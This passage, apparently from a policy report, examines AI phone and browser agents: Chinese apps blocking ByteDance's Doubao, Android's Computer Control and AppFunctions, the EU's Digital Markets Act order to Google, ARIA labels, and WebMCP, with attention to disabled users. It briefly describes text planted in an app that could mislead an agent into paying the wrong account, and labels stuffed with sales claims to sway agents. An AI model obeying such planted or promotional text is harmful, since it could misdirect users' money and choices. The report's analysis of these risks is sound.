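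The refusals were not inevitable. In the June commentary on the Guangzhou order, the columnist who attacked SAEP in September had praised ByteDance for negotiating with app companies one by one and mentioned a possible agreement with Alibaba.

### Security or commercial rivalry

Defenders of the blocking point to the harm a misused or mistaken agent could do. The banks are concerned about fraud. Xu Ke, a law professor quoted in *科技观察:“端侧智能体”将走向何方* (Ma, 2026), adds that most users don't know what they have authorised. Xu also raises the issue of other people's consent. If someone asks an agent to suggest a restaurant based on a chat with a friend, the agent reads the friend's messages even though the friend hasn't agreed to it.

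Others see the dispute as a fight over customers. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University whom Sacks quotes, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Jiang Guoqiang and Mei Zhen, two lawyers at a seminar at Fudan University's law school, argued that commercial interest was the real reason for the bans and that security was often just the public explanation. TMTPost's *算力不再是AI Agent的天花板，生态围墙才是？*, a commentary from November 2026, also describes the barriers between Chinese apps as commercial. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest taxi skips the advertisements and recommendations that fund the apps it uses.

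There is some evidence for both motives in ByteDance's list. Four companies account for 113 of the 151 refusals, or about three quarters, and all four compete with ByteDance in at least one market. The list also includes rival AI apps such as DeepSeek and Kimi, where an agent could do less financial damage than in a banking app. But it also includes Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, China Merchants Bank and apps from Ezviz, which makes home security products, and their caution is easy to understand without any rivalry. Tencent and Alibaba have both motives, since they compete with ByteDance and hold people's private messages and money. The list doesn't include reasons for the refusals, so it isn't enough to show which motive mattered more.

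A better test would be how a company treats its own agent. Mei described the EU's approach, which requires the largest platforms to give outside assistants the same access they give their own. If a company lets its own assistant place orders in its app but forbids Doubao from doing so, it needs a security reason that applies only to Doubao.

Most speakers at the Fudan seminar thought a platform should not demand a second authorisation for everyday tasks, but they accepted extra checks for payments. Chi Cheng, a lawyer who spoke there, suggested that the agent handle bookings and searches but leave decisions about money to the user, or at least ask for a separate confirmation. Experts at the seminar Ma reports called instead for dual or even multiple authorisation. China's legal and technical specialists are divided, though many on both sides would treat payments more strictly than a search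 for a taxi.

### Disabled people's place in the dispute

The dispute began with the objection that phone makers were misusing a function for disabled people, yet disabled people have had little part in it. Neither software industry standard lists a disability organisation among its drafters. The closest connection is that T/SIA 050's bibliography includes government guidance from 2020, which the China Disabled Persons' Federation issued jointly with the industry ministry. Legal Daily, Wang, Ning and the report on the second seminar quote lawyers, computer scientists and policy researchers, none of whom speaks for a disability group.

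Their absence matters because some of the arguments change when the user is disabled. A screen reader also reads a friend's messages aloud, and nobody expects a blind person to ask the friend first. Xu's objection is stronger against an agent that sends the conversation to a remote server. But the problem then is where the messages go, and a rule about that would be fairer to blind users than a ban on reading the screen.

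Dual authorisation has the same difficulty. Companies that refuse Doubao through SAEP still allow screen readers, so a blind person can open WeChat with one. Someone who finds a screen reader or switch control too slow and manages better with an agent has no such alternative in 151 apps. T/SIA 050 recognises this person's need for the accessibility permission but lets every app refuse the agent that uses it. A rule on dual authorisation could require an app that refuses a disabled customer's agent to give a specific security reason and offer another way to do the task.

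## Android's separate channels for agents and the EU order to open them

The Doubao assistant can tap in any app on the phone because ZTE gave it the INJECT_EVENTS permission. Google has built two narrower channels into Android. Computer Control lets an assistant operate particular apps on a virtual display, and AppFunctions lets it call actions that an app's developer has declared. An assistant that uses them doesn't need an accessibility service. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to these channels as its own assistant, Gemini.

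### How Computer Control works

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the £84 electricity bill and record the payment in a budgeting app. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, a guide for developers, the process goes like this:

1. The assistant requests a session and names the apps it wants to operate. It can name up to six, which it uses one after another. Only an assistant that came with the phone and holds a privileged permission, ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL, can make this request. Android runs one session at a time.
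2. Android displays a window asking the user to let the assistant operate the electricity and budgeting apps.
3. If the user agrees, Android runs the electricity app on a virtual display, much as a phone casts an app to a television. The assistant takes a screenshot, chooses an action, and sends the app a tap, a swipe or some text. It then takes another screenshot and continues.
4. The assistant can hand the app over to the user, who checks the amount and presses "Pay". The user can also ask to take over.

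The user can do something else on the phone while Gemini works. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* describes a notification that stays at the top of the screen throughout and that the user can't dismiss. Selecting "View progress" shows Gemini's actions as they happen, according to AndroidGuys' *Google details security and privacy framework for Gemini Intelligence on Android*. Google also plans to show users which assistants were active in the previous 24 hours and which apps they used. That record could help someone check whether an assistant was involved in a payment they don't remember requesting.

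The list of named apps should limit the damage from planted text. If a message in the electricity app contained instructions to copy something from the user's emails, the assistant would have to request a session that included the email app. But the list wouldn't stop a message from misleading the assistant into paying the wrong account within the electricity app.

Google's guide is also unclear about how often Android asks for consent. It says in one place that the consent window appears when the assistant first tries to operate an app, and in another that it appears when the assistant requests a session. If one approval covers all later sessions, someone who let an assistant check a balance in March might get no warning before it opens the same app in June. The guide gives no time limit for a session either.

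The guide recommends, but does not require, that developers have the assistant hand over to the user at the payment page to confirm the transaction. An assistant could therefore press "Pay" itself, just as an assistant that uses an accessibility service can.

The electricity company has even less say, because its app needs no changes to work with Computer Control and the guide describes no step at which the company agrees. ByteDance now lets app developers refuse, so in this respect it gives them more control than Google's guide describes.

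### What an app declares through AppFunctions

To let assistants pay bills through AppFunctions, the electricity company writes a function in its app and marks it as one that assistants may call. The company declares the function's name, a description of what it does, the inputs it needs, and what it returns. The inputs might be an account number and an amount, and the function might return a receipt number.

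Android keeps an index of the functions that installed apps have declared. When the user asks the assistant to pay the bill, it searches this index. Its language model then picks a function by its description and fills in the inputs, though a vague description could still mislead it. Android passes the call to the electricity app, which runs its own code and returns the receipt number.

The company chooses which functions to declare. It could declare one that fetches the bill but none that pays it, which would keep every payment on its own screen. Computer Control does not give it that choice. However, developers have to declare functions in advance, and an assistant has to use the screen in any app without them.

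The table compares both channels with the accessibility service.

| | Accessibility service | Computer Control | AppFunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any developer, once the user enables the service | An assistant that came with the phone and holds the privileged permission | Gemini, until Google opens it to rivals |
| Which apps | All of them, unless the service's developer sets a limit | Up to six named apps per session | Apps whose developers have declared functions |
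| How long | Until someone turns the service off | One session, with no stated time limit | One call |
| What the user sees | The app changing on the screen, unless something covers it | A request for consent and, with Gemini, a permanent notification and an optional live view | Whatever the assistant or the app chooses to show |
| How it ends | The user turns the service off or removes the app, which malware often prevents | The task ends or the user takes over | The app returns a result |

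Computer Control suits a single task much better than an accessibility service does. Most people who want a bill paid have no reason to let an app read everything on their phone for months. A screen reader still needs that broader access.

### What the Commission ordered

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that sets rules for "gatekeepers", the very large platforms through which other companies reach customers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the operating system features that its own services use. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted a decision specifying how Google must do this for AI services on Android, which about 60% of mobile users in the EU use. The decision is legally binding, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). It cannot lead directly to a fine,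 but Google could face a separate investigation if it doesn't comply.

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a Q&A page, lists 11 features for calling up an assistant, giving it context, letting it act, and giving it computing resources. Computer Control comes under "screen automation", and AppFunctions under "structured on-device integration". Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, lists 12. The extra one appears to be integration with Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Calendar, which the Commission includes under structured integration.

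Google has to offer all 11 features free of charge, including on phones from other manufacturers. A rival's access must work as well as Gemini's, without more cumbersome settings, and must not depend on the user making the rival the phone's default assistant. When Google adds a function to one of these features for Gemini, it has to offer that function to rivals at the same time.

According to Google's guide, any assistant that a phone maker preinstalls can use Computer Control, while the Commission says that Google reserves it for services such as Gemini. Under either account, a company whose assistant people download from a store can't get the permission to use it.

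Such a company has few alternatives, because Google no longer allows general agents on the Play Store to use the accessibility API autonomously. Google announced this ban months before the Commission opened its proceedings on 27 January 2026, so the ban was not a response to them. Until the order takes effect, the maker of a general agent needs a deal with a phone maker to get comparable access.

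The main deadlines are these.

| Date | What Google has to do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft terms for certifying assistants, for comment by the Commission and others |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications, with a decision on each within four weeks |
| 1 August 2027 | Put most of the measures into effect, in Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, in Android 19 |

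### The case for opening the channels

The economist Fiona Scott Morton argued for the order while it was still a draft. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on that phone can't reach them any other way. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026) compares Google's control of these features with its search deals. Google paid phone makers, browser companies and Apple tens of billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default, and rivals never got enough searches to improve. Assistants also improve with use, so keeping rivals out for a few years could decide which assistants win the market.

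Scott Morton thinks acting early is better than bringing a competition case after a monopoly has formed, since more than a decade of cases over Google Search achieved little. The comparison with Search has limits, because tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day under the normal isolation between apps, as Google points out in its response to the order. Those assistants can answer questions but cannot order a taxi in another company's app, which is the kind of service the order concerns.

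Scott Morton also supports the rule against extra settings, because platforms have defeated earlier remedies by surrounding the user's choice with warnings. But warnings can also protect people. The accessibility service's "full control" warning is meant to make people pause, and many victims of banking malware would have been better off if they had hesitated. Under the order, Google can still show a stern warning before an assistant operates someone's apps, but it would have to show Gemini's users the same one.

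### Certification and who controls it

The April draft drew heavy criticism over security. Apple (2026) objected that the draft relied on users' consent alone, although people cannot meaningfully manage lasting permissions that span the whole phone. The Cloak and Dagger study supports this objection. Apple suggested having a trusted agent in the operating system carry out rival assistants' requests, somewhat like the central agent in the Aura design. This could filter out dangerous requests, but it would also put Google's agent between every rival and the user's apps. Apple has a stake in the outcome because the same article of the DMA applies to the iPhone.

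Two think tanks were also critical. ITIF (2026) said the draft would amount to "de facto public utility regulation" of Google. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) proposed giving every app basic access and limiting deep access to products certified under the EU's cybersecurity law.

The final decision similarly lets Google require an assistant to meet privacy, security and integrity standards before it gets access to five of the 11 features. The five features are screen automation, structured integration, control of system settings, central access to the data that apps store on the phone, and "context-aware intelligence", which uses what is happening on the phone to offer suggestions. Google cannot add commercial conditions. Both Google and independent certifiers will assess applicants.

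Wolters Kluwer's commentary presents this as a retreat. The five features are the ones a rival most needs, and Google will write the terms. Some of the conditions are also hard to test. For example, an assistant may have to show that it is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", but there is no agreed way to measure this. In 2025 the Commission told Apple that a gatekeeper may not decide which companies benefit from Article 6(7). The commentary suggests that the Commission now regards agents as riskier than the headphones and watches in Apple's case. That distinction seems reasonable, given how easily planted text misleads agents.

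The order will also be hard to enforce, according to the commentary. The draft often required Google to open a particular API, which outsiders could test. The final version more often requires an equivalent result, so the Commission would have to compare how a rival's assistant and Gemini perform. Google will publish fewer of its progress reports by default, so competitors will have less to check.

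### Google's objections

Google thinks the decision gives away too much. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who both work on Android's security at Google, acknowledge progress since the draft. They welcome the certification process but object to the gaps they see in it.

One is that users must be able to override certification and give an uncertified app access to functions such as screen automation. Kleidermacher and Liderman say such loopholes help scammers, who are good at talking people through a phone's settings. The concern is well founded, because criminals already talk people through giving apps access to the accessibility service. The Commission says in its questions and answers that users will decide which assistants can access which features and that EU privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply, but it does not describe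 the override there.

The override's danger would depend on its design. Google could copy its existing obstacles to accessibility access, such as the block during calls with unknown numbers. The DMA lets Google take security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. But Google and the Commission could easily disagree about whether such a block is proportionate or just a way to hold back Gemini's rivals.

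Google also objects to the outside certifiers, because apps could gain access through them "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". This is hard to reconcile with Wolters Kluwer's account of the measures, in which Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certifications, and can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. Google may mean only that it cannot veto individual applications. Google wants the final decision on approving, suspending and removing assistants, arguing that it and the phone makers have the best information about threats.

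That information is most valuable when an assistant misbehaves after release. It is less necessary for the initial assessment, and Google has an obvious conflict of interest when it decides whether to admit a competitor. Letting outside experts approve an assistant while Google can suspend it quickly, as Wolters Kluwer describes, seems sensible.

Google's strongest objection may be to the features that need no certification, including "ambient data", the live feed from the microphone, camera and screen. According to Kleidermacher and Liderman, Google must make this feed available to any app, even though malware developers want this kind of continuous access. The Commission replies that rivals will face the same consent and awareness conditions as Google. Equal conditions are fair for competition, but they don't make an unknown developer as trustworthy as a company that regulators can easily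 find.

Google supports its argument with figures on scams in general, such as $442 billion lost worldwide in a year. These show that fraud is serious but don't measure how much of it depends on deep access to a phone. In most of Singapore's reported scam cases, for example, victims made the transfers themselves. Twelve outside experts also signed the post, calling for the Commission to consult security specialists closely. Several work for companies that test or certify products, so they know the subject well but could also earn money from a strict scheme. One of them, from Applus+ Laboratories, thinks competition and security are both achievable.

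In an earlier post, *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, Google argues that phone makers already vet the assistants they build in, and that the order removes this safeguard. The Chinese experience makes such vetting less reassuring, since ZTE presumably vetted Doubao and banks still objected to it.

### The court action

On 28 September 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision in full or in part. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the case as T-639/26. Google is also challenging a separate decision that requires it to share search data. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* quotes Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, as saying the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android". Most of his statement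 was about the privacy of people's searches, which is unrelated to Computer Control.

The Commission has not accused Google of breaking these requirements (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*). Its decision sets out what Google must do to comply, and the court will consider whether the Commission had the right to demand it.

Under the EU treaties, challenging a decision in court does not suspend it unless the court orders a suspension, so Google still has to publish its draft terms by 1 February. Because such cases can take years, Google may have to open Computer Control before the court rules. A partial annulment could later change who keeps access.

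### What disabled people could gain or lose

The order is about competition between AI companies. The Commission's questions and answers don't mention accessibility services or disabled people, and neither does its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*, which invited comments on the draft in April and May. Anyone could respond, but the Commission especially wanted to hear from AI companies and phone makers.

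Disabled people could still benefit a good deal. Someone who has trouble holding a phone could call up their preferred assistant by voice while the screen is off. The Commission's examples for ambient data include sound detection, which could alert a deaf person to a smoke alarm, as well as live guidance about the screen and object recognition, which a blind person could use every day. An app that listens for alarms has to run continuously in the background, which is the same access that worries Google. Certification for ambient data would therefore protect people from malware but place some burden on small developers of such apps.

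Moving agents to their own channels should also reduce their use of the accessibility API. If agents can pay bills through Computer Control, far fewer people need to accept a warning about "full control" of the phone. A general-purpose app that still asked for accessibility access would look more suspicious, which would help security companies and banks spot trojans. Google could restrict the accessibility API further without taking agents away from people who like them.

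Many disabled people rely on automation apps that do not carry the isAccessibilityTool label. Google has tolerated these apps partly because it had no good replacement, and there is a risk that it will become less tolerant once it can point to Computer Control as one. Computer Control would be a poor substitute for an automation rule that replaces ten taps with one, because the app would need certification or an override and the user might have to approve each session.

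Disabled people could also lose allies, because people whose agents use a separate channel would have no reason to complain about banking apps that block accessibility services.

The effect on investment in accessibility is harder to judge. Agents that read the accessibility tree would give app developers a reason to label their buttons, but neither channel does, because an assistant using Computer Control works from screenshots, according to Google. Developers were already neglecting labels before agents had any influence, though, so the channels mostly remove a chance of improvement.

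Apps still need labels when an assistant uses them through Computer Control. When the assistant hands over the electricity app so that a blind user can approve the £84, the user has to navigate the company's own payment page with a screen reader. If the "Pay" button has no label, the user can get stuck there. App developers who expect assistants to hand over payments should label at least that page. The live view of the assistant's work is also no use to a blind user unless a screen reader can describe what is happening.

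### Whether makers of assistive technology can use the new channels

AppFunctions could be very useful to assistive technology. Someone who operates a phone with a single switch may need dozens of presses to move through a billing app. If the app declares a function for paying a bill, the switch control software could offer "Pay electricity, £84" as one menu item, followed by a confirmation. The software would not need a language model, because the user makes the choice. Developers would then have reason to declare good functions for disabled customers as well as for agents.

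It is unclear whether the developer of a switch control could get this access. The final measures, as Wolters Kluwer quotes them, require certified assistants to have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let them interpret what the user wants and act on it autonomously. A switch control has no such capabilities, and its users would not want it to act autonomously. The Commission says non-AI services can request access to the certified features through a separate process. It gives AI services an application date and a four-week limit for decisions, but its explanation includes no date, time limit or criteria for the separate process.

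An AI agent for people with motor impairments can keep using the accessibility API, where Google exempts verified accessibility tools from the ban on autonomous use, or its developer can apply for certification as an assistant. The accessibility API is available now and gives the agent access to every app. Certification would give users the protection of limited sessions, which they need as much as anyone. Ideally, the agent would use Computer Control for errands and the accessibility service only when its user wants help with whatever is on the screen.

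The cost of certification could determine whether a small developer can use the features. Wolters Kluwer describes conditions that include keeping up with new weaknesses in AI and having procedures to check the assistant's resilience. A charity or a pair of volunteers may lack the staff that a large company has for this work. Google can't charge for access to the features, but the Commission doesn't explain who pays an outside certifier.

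Some developers may object to registering with Google at all. FSFE's *DMA* (2026), the Free Software Foundation Europe's response to the consultation, asks the Commission to keep access to these features separate from a Google programme that requires Android developers to identify themselves, sign contracts and pay a fee. Registration makes it harder for criminals to hide, but it could exclude volunteers who give away assistive technology outside the Play Store. Their users might then be able to connect these tools to the features only through the override that Google dislikes.

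A wrongful suspension could also do more harm to disabled people than to other users. According to Wolters Kluwer's commentary, Google's automated abuse detection has produced false alarms before. If Google wrongly suspends a shopping assistant, its customers can shop without it, but if it suspends a tool used by someone who cannot use the touchscreen, that person may be unable to call for help. Google could reduce this danger by having a person review any suspension of a tool that disabled people depend on, and by keeping the tool's basic functions running unless it is actively causing harm.

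Google must publish the draft terms by 1 February 2027, and disability organisations and assistive technology developers will then be able to comment on them. They could ask for the separate process to have the same four-week limit as certification, and for an assessment that a small developer can afford. Google must publish the final terms by 1 May, leaving at most three months for comments.

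## Web accessibility labels read by browser agents

Google's new channels let assistants on Android work without the accessibility tree. On the web, OpenAI at first encouraged developers to improve the tree. It launched Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025. OpenAI told website owners in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that they could add ARIA tags to help ChatGPT's agent work on their sites. If companies label their pages to attract agents, blind people could get the same labels without asking for them.

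### OpenAI's advice

OpenAI explained in its FAQ *Publishers and Developers* that Atlas used ARIA attributes, "the same labels and roles that support screen readers", to interpret a page and its controls. OpenAI advised developers to follow ARIA best practices and add descriptive roles, labels and states to buttons, menus and forms.

According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, Atlas was due to stop working on 9 August 2026, and its functions were moving to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The web address for the ARIA advice now leads to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, which doesn't mention ARIA. Neither notice explains whether the newer products read ARIA labels. Correct labels that site owners added for Atlas are still useful, because screen readers use them.

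Google offers similar guidance through Lighthouse, its tool for testing web pages. AI Agent Store (2026), a directory of AI agents, reports that Lighthouse now has an "Agentic Browsing" audit, which checks whether controls have names, the accessibility tree is sound, and the layout stays still. The audit could influence more developers than OpenAI's advice did, because many already use Lighthouse.

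Some accessibility specialists disliked the emphasis on ARIA in OpenAI's Atlas guidance. HTML5 Accessibility's *ChatGPT sez Build with semantics first* describes it as one of the most troubling parts of the guidance. ARIA changes what the accessibility tree contains, but not how a control behaves. If a developer makes a "Pay" button from a generic element and adds the role "button", a screen reader announces a button, but pressing Enter does nothing unless the developer also adds keyboard handling. An ordinary HTML button responds to the keyboard automatically.

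ARIA best practices also include using ordinary HTML instead of ARIA where it is sufficient, so OpenAI's full advice was better than its critics suggest. But developers who read only the launch announcement would have learned only to add tags.

### How a bad label affects a person and an agent

Suppose the electricity company's website has two picture buttons beside the £84 bill, one showing the word "View" and the other "Pay". The table shows what happens with the "Pay" button.

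| Label in the code | What a screen reader announces | Agent that reads only the tree | Agent that also receives a screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay" | "Pay, button" | Can identify the button | Can identify the button |
| None | "Button" | Has to guess from the button's position | Can read "Pay" in the picture |
| "View", copied from the other button by mistake | "View, button" | May pay the bill while trying to look at it | Receives two conflicting names and may use either |

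A wrong label is more dangerous to a blind user than a missing one because it sounds normal. When a label is missing, the user at least knows that something is wrong. Some screen readers can then try to recognise the text in the picture, or the user can ask someone for help.

An agent that uses screenshots can more easily work around a missing label, which gives a company less reason to fix it. If agents can still pay, the company may never learn that the missing label stops blind customers from paying. SitePoint reports that most commercial agents combine screenshots with the page's code or accessibility tree, although some rely mainly on one or the other.

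An agent can complete some tasks that a keyboard user can't. For example, it can click a "Pay" button that responds only to a mouse. A successful test with an agent therefore doesn't show that the page works with a screen reader.

### The commercial argument for better labels

tianpan.co's *The Accessibility Tree Is Your Newest Public API* (2026) puts the hopeful case plainly. Companies have put off fixing unlabelled buttons for years because the people affected were mostly disabled users. Now the same faults can also stop a business partner's agent from working. The post predicts that teams will quickly fix bugs they had long ignored once an important partnership breaks.

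Marketers took notice of Atlas. Kick Point, a marketing agency, published a guide to ARIA for the browser, and Prerender, a web technology company, told site owners that accessibility now determined whether Atlas could discover their content. This interest doesn't show that anyone labelled their pages correctly as a result.

Even if the prediction comes true, agents would give companies a reason to fix only some barriers. WebAIM (2025) found an average of 29.6 pieces of low-contrast text per home page, which was 58% of all the errors it detected. An agent that reads the accessibility tree doesn't need good contrast, and models can read screenshot text that is too faint for people. Companies would have more reason to fix missing form labels and empty buttons, because these cause trouble for agents as well as blind people.

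### What the yearly surveys show

WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, tests the home pages of the million most popular websites every year. The table compares its scan from February 2025, before Atlas, with the one from February 2026. The 2025 figures come from WebAIM's report. For 2026, the average number of errors comes from WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility*, the share of pages with failures from Ott's *This, Still Not for Everyone* (2026), and the other figures from Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026).

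| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average detected errors per page | 51 | 56.1 |
| Pages with at least one detected failure of the accessibility guidelines | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Pages with an unlabelled form field | 48.2% | 51% |
| Pages with an empty button | 29.6% | 30.6% |
| Average ARIA attributes per page | 106 | 133 |
| Average errors on pages with ARIA | 57 | 59.1 |
| Average errors on pages without ARIA | 27 | 42 |

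Pages therefore gained more ARIA but did not become better labelled. This is evidence against rapid improvement, but a weak test of the commercial argument. Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026) notes that WebAIM ran the scan in February, four months after Atlas launched, when it was available only on Macs. WebAIM also tests home pages, whereas an agent that pays a bill or orders shopping spends much of its time on forms deeper in the site.

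The decline in 2026 also mostly reverses a single year of improvement. In 2024, WebAIM found 56.8 errors per page and failures on 95.9% of pages. Ott thinks a statistician would probably treat the change in the share of failing pages as normal variation.

Another survey, the Web Almanac, found that the median Lighthouse accessibility score rose by 1% between 2024 and 2025. WebAIM also found an improvement over that period. Both surveys use automated tests, which according to the Web Almanac detect fewer than half of accessibility errors. A test can easily find a button with no name, but it usually can't detect that a button named "View" makes a payment.

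Between the two scans, average errors rose by 15 on pages without ARIA and by only about two on pages with it, so the extra ARIA shouldn't be blamed for most of the new errors. WebAIM warned in 2025 that pages with ARIA are more complex and might have more errors anyway. The surveys can't show how much of the new ARIA developers added for agents, since ARIA use had already grown by 18.5% in the year before the 2025 scan.

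Nexer Digital links the poor results to more complex pages and a growing reliance on automation and AI. If that is right, AI may so far have harmed accessibility more by helping people build inaccessible pages than it has helped by giving developers a reason to add labels for agents.

Other evidence also suggests that commercial pressure alone won't achieve much. Shops already lose sales when disabled customers can't use their sites, yet WebAIM found an average of 71.2 errors on shopping home pages in 2025, 40% more than on home pages overall. The 2026 scan showed no visible improvement, although the European Accessibility Act had applied for eight months. Many of the million sites scanned fall outside that law, but if a legal duty had no visible effect so soon, a paragraph of advice from OpenAI was unlikely to have one.

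In the Tactile evaluation, Codex gained more on well-labelled apps, which gives some support to the idea that labels matter to agents. But those apps also involved different tasks, so labels may not explain the whole difference. A more direct test would compare an agent's performance on two copies of the same website, one with labels and one without. It should include agents with and without screenshots, because a company has little commercial reason to add a missing label if agents can manage without it.

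### Labels written to influence agents

*OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO* (Roselli, 2025) connects OpenAI's advice with search engine optimisation, the practice of making pages rank higher in search results. Website owners have long stuffed pages with keywords for search engines, and they could do the same with labels for agents. The electricity company might change "Pay" to "Pay your bill with Britain's best-value green energy supplier". This might make an agent more likely to recommend the company, but a blind customer would have to listen to the advertisement every time they reached the button.

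In June 2026 Matthew Atkinson, a member of the Technical Architecture Group (TAG) at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, said that people were putting text meant for agents into ARIA attributes. The minutes in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026) give no examples or numbers, so the practice may be rare.

Agents, like blind people, usually need short and accurate labels to operate a page. A company that wants an agent to pay a bill therefore has a reason to provide them. A shop competing to have an agent choose its product has less reason, because it might gain sales by putting sales claims in its labels. Companies that make agents could remove much of that gain by having the agents ignore such claims.

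Developers may also add labels without checking them with disabled people. In 2025, WebAIM found that 35% of ARIA menus introduced barriers because they lacked other code they needed. AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) reports that people testing with assistive technology still find problems on pages that pass automated checks. For example, when a payment window opens, the screen reader may stay on the page behind it, which adding more labels would not fix.

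### WebMCP

WebMCP, which Google and Microsoft are developing, could let agents avoid labels altogether. It works much like AppFunctions on Android, except that websites declare the functions, known as "tools". Developers can write tools in JavaScript (the imperative method) or add descriptions to an HTML form (the declarative method).

Google began testing WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools to AI agents, with website developers in Chrome 149. According to PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers' hands at last*, an agent has to open a site before it can tell whether the site offers tools. If an electricity company provides a payment tool, the agent doesn't need to find the "Pay" button, so the company no longer loses payments from agents when the button's label is missing.

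Apple's Safari team opposed WebMCP on 11 June 2026 (Osman, 2026, *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility*). The team argues that if an agent has trouble with a page, developers should improve the HTML and ARIA, which would also help people who use assistive technology. Grigsby (2026), in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, wants W3C to adopt this as a general design principle. The Safari team also objects that an agent still has to choose a tool from a description that may be ambiguous or false (quoted in hidde.blog, *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*).

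Farolino (2026), who works on WebMCP at Google, replies that agents need more than better labels. Farolino cites tests by independent developers in which WebMCP was three to eight times cheaper and four to five times faster than operating the page. Farolino also notes that Apple's Siri operates Mac apps through declared actions, even though those apps tend to be very accessible. This is a good reply to the claim that better labels would be enough, but it doesn't address the worry that companies will neglect labels once agents stop needing them.

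Yoav Weiss is deploying WebMCP on Shopify's online shops, which already offer tools for searching the catalogue, managing orders and looking up store policies. He supports tools because he doesn't think HTML could include a standard element for every such task.

In W3C's July *APA Weekly Teleconference* (2026), accessibility specialists argued that information for agents should stay out of the accessibility tree, because developers might fill ARIA with text that is useless to disabled people. According to the group's August minutes, WebMCP's developers replied that WebMCP has nothing to do with the tree, which was the answer the group wanted (W3C, 2026). The specialists' view is compatible with the Safari team's position. An accurate name for the "Pay" button belongs in the tree because it helps everyone, but instructions on when an agent should recommend the company do not.

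Keeping the information agents read separate from what screen readers read protects screen reader users from clutter but could leave them with fewer functions. One member of the accessibility group asked whether people who use assistive technology would know that a site had extra features available only through an agent. Some people may not want an agent running all the time, for privacy or security reasons. An accessibility developer quoted in *Concerns about coherent user-agent experience* expects website owners to have trouble keeping the two versions equivalent, since many already neglect disabled users even when they want to help them.

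On 26 October, the W3C TAG published its provisional views on WebMCP. The group sees value in it but is concerned that some websites could become usable only by agents. Some members also fear that developers will lose a reason to build accessible pages.

Some members want Google and Microsoft to finish the form-based method before they release the JavaScript one. This would help disabled people if the forms were visible and properly labelled, because a company that wanted agents to pay bills would also have to maintain a form that its customers could use. A hidden form made only for agents would not help them and could add clutter for screen reader users. But developers in the Chrome trial strongly prefer JavaScript. By Farolino's August count, they had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times and form-based tools about 20,000 times.

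## AI agents offered in place of accessible design

Some people hope that agents will make accessible pages unnecessary, because an agent could operate a badly built website for a disabled person. In August 2025 a blind user of ChatGPT agent, a tool that operates a browser on OpenAI's computers, wrote that it made "every single web design platform or website accessible" (Stephen, 2025, in *Holy Mary mother of everything!*). Companies that sold accessibility overlays had already made a similar promise to website owners.

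### The accessiBe case

An accessibility overlay is an add-on that is supposed to repair a website's accessibility problems automatically. It changes the page in each visitor's browser but leaves the faults in the website's own code. It is unrelated to the Android overlays used in tapjacking.

The company accessiBe sold an overlay, accessWidget, which it claimed could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard for accessible web pages. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that these claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated, and that accessiBe had made paid articles and reviews look like independent opinions. According to Hunton's *AI Company Required to Pay $1 Million for Falsely Touting Capabilities*, the FTC alleged that accessiBe sometimes asked reviewers to remove the word "sponsored".

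accessiBe settled, so the FTC never had to prove its allegations. The final order, from April 2025, requires the company to pay $1 million. It also bars accessiBe from claiming that its automated products can make any website compliant, or keep it compliant, unless it has evidence. Roselli (2025), in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, dismissed the payment as "the cost of doing business".

Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Orders accessiBe to Pay $1M for Misleading Claims* says many businesses bought tools like accessiBe's overlay because they promised a cheap solution, even though advocacy groups and people suing over inaccessible websites insisted they did not work. LFLegal (2025), a disability law website, called the overlay "a thorn in the side" and welcomed the FTC's action.

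Agents have an advantage over overlays because disabled people can choose an agent and stop using it if it doesn't help. An agent may also complete a task without repairing the page. But a company could use either product as an excuse to leave its website as it is.

### Tasks that agents make possible

Stephen spent about six hours having ChatGPT agent build a website in Wix, a web design service. The agent wrote text, placed images, and chose fonts and colours. When another forum member asked whether a sighted person had checked the site, Stephen replied that a spouse had found it perfect. Even with a fully accessible version of Wix, Stephen couldn't have seen whether the colours went together.

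Shopping involves similar visual judgements. In *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2026) asked 12 blind and low-vision Koreans to shop with OpenAI's Operator agent. A researcher typed in their spoken requests to avoid speech recognition errors. Participants asked which colours went together, what was fashionable and what reviewers thought. A screen reader can't answer such questions unless the shop has written the answers down.

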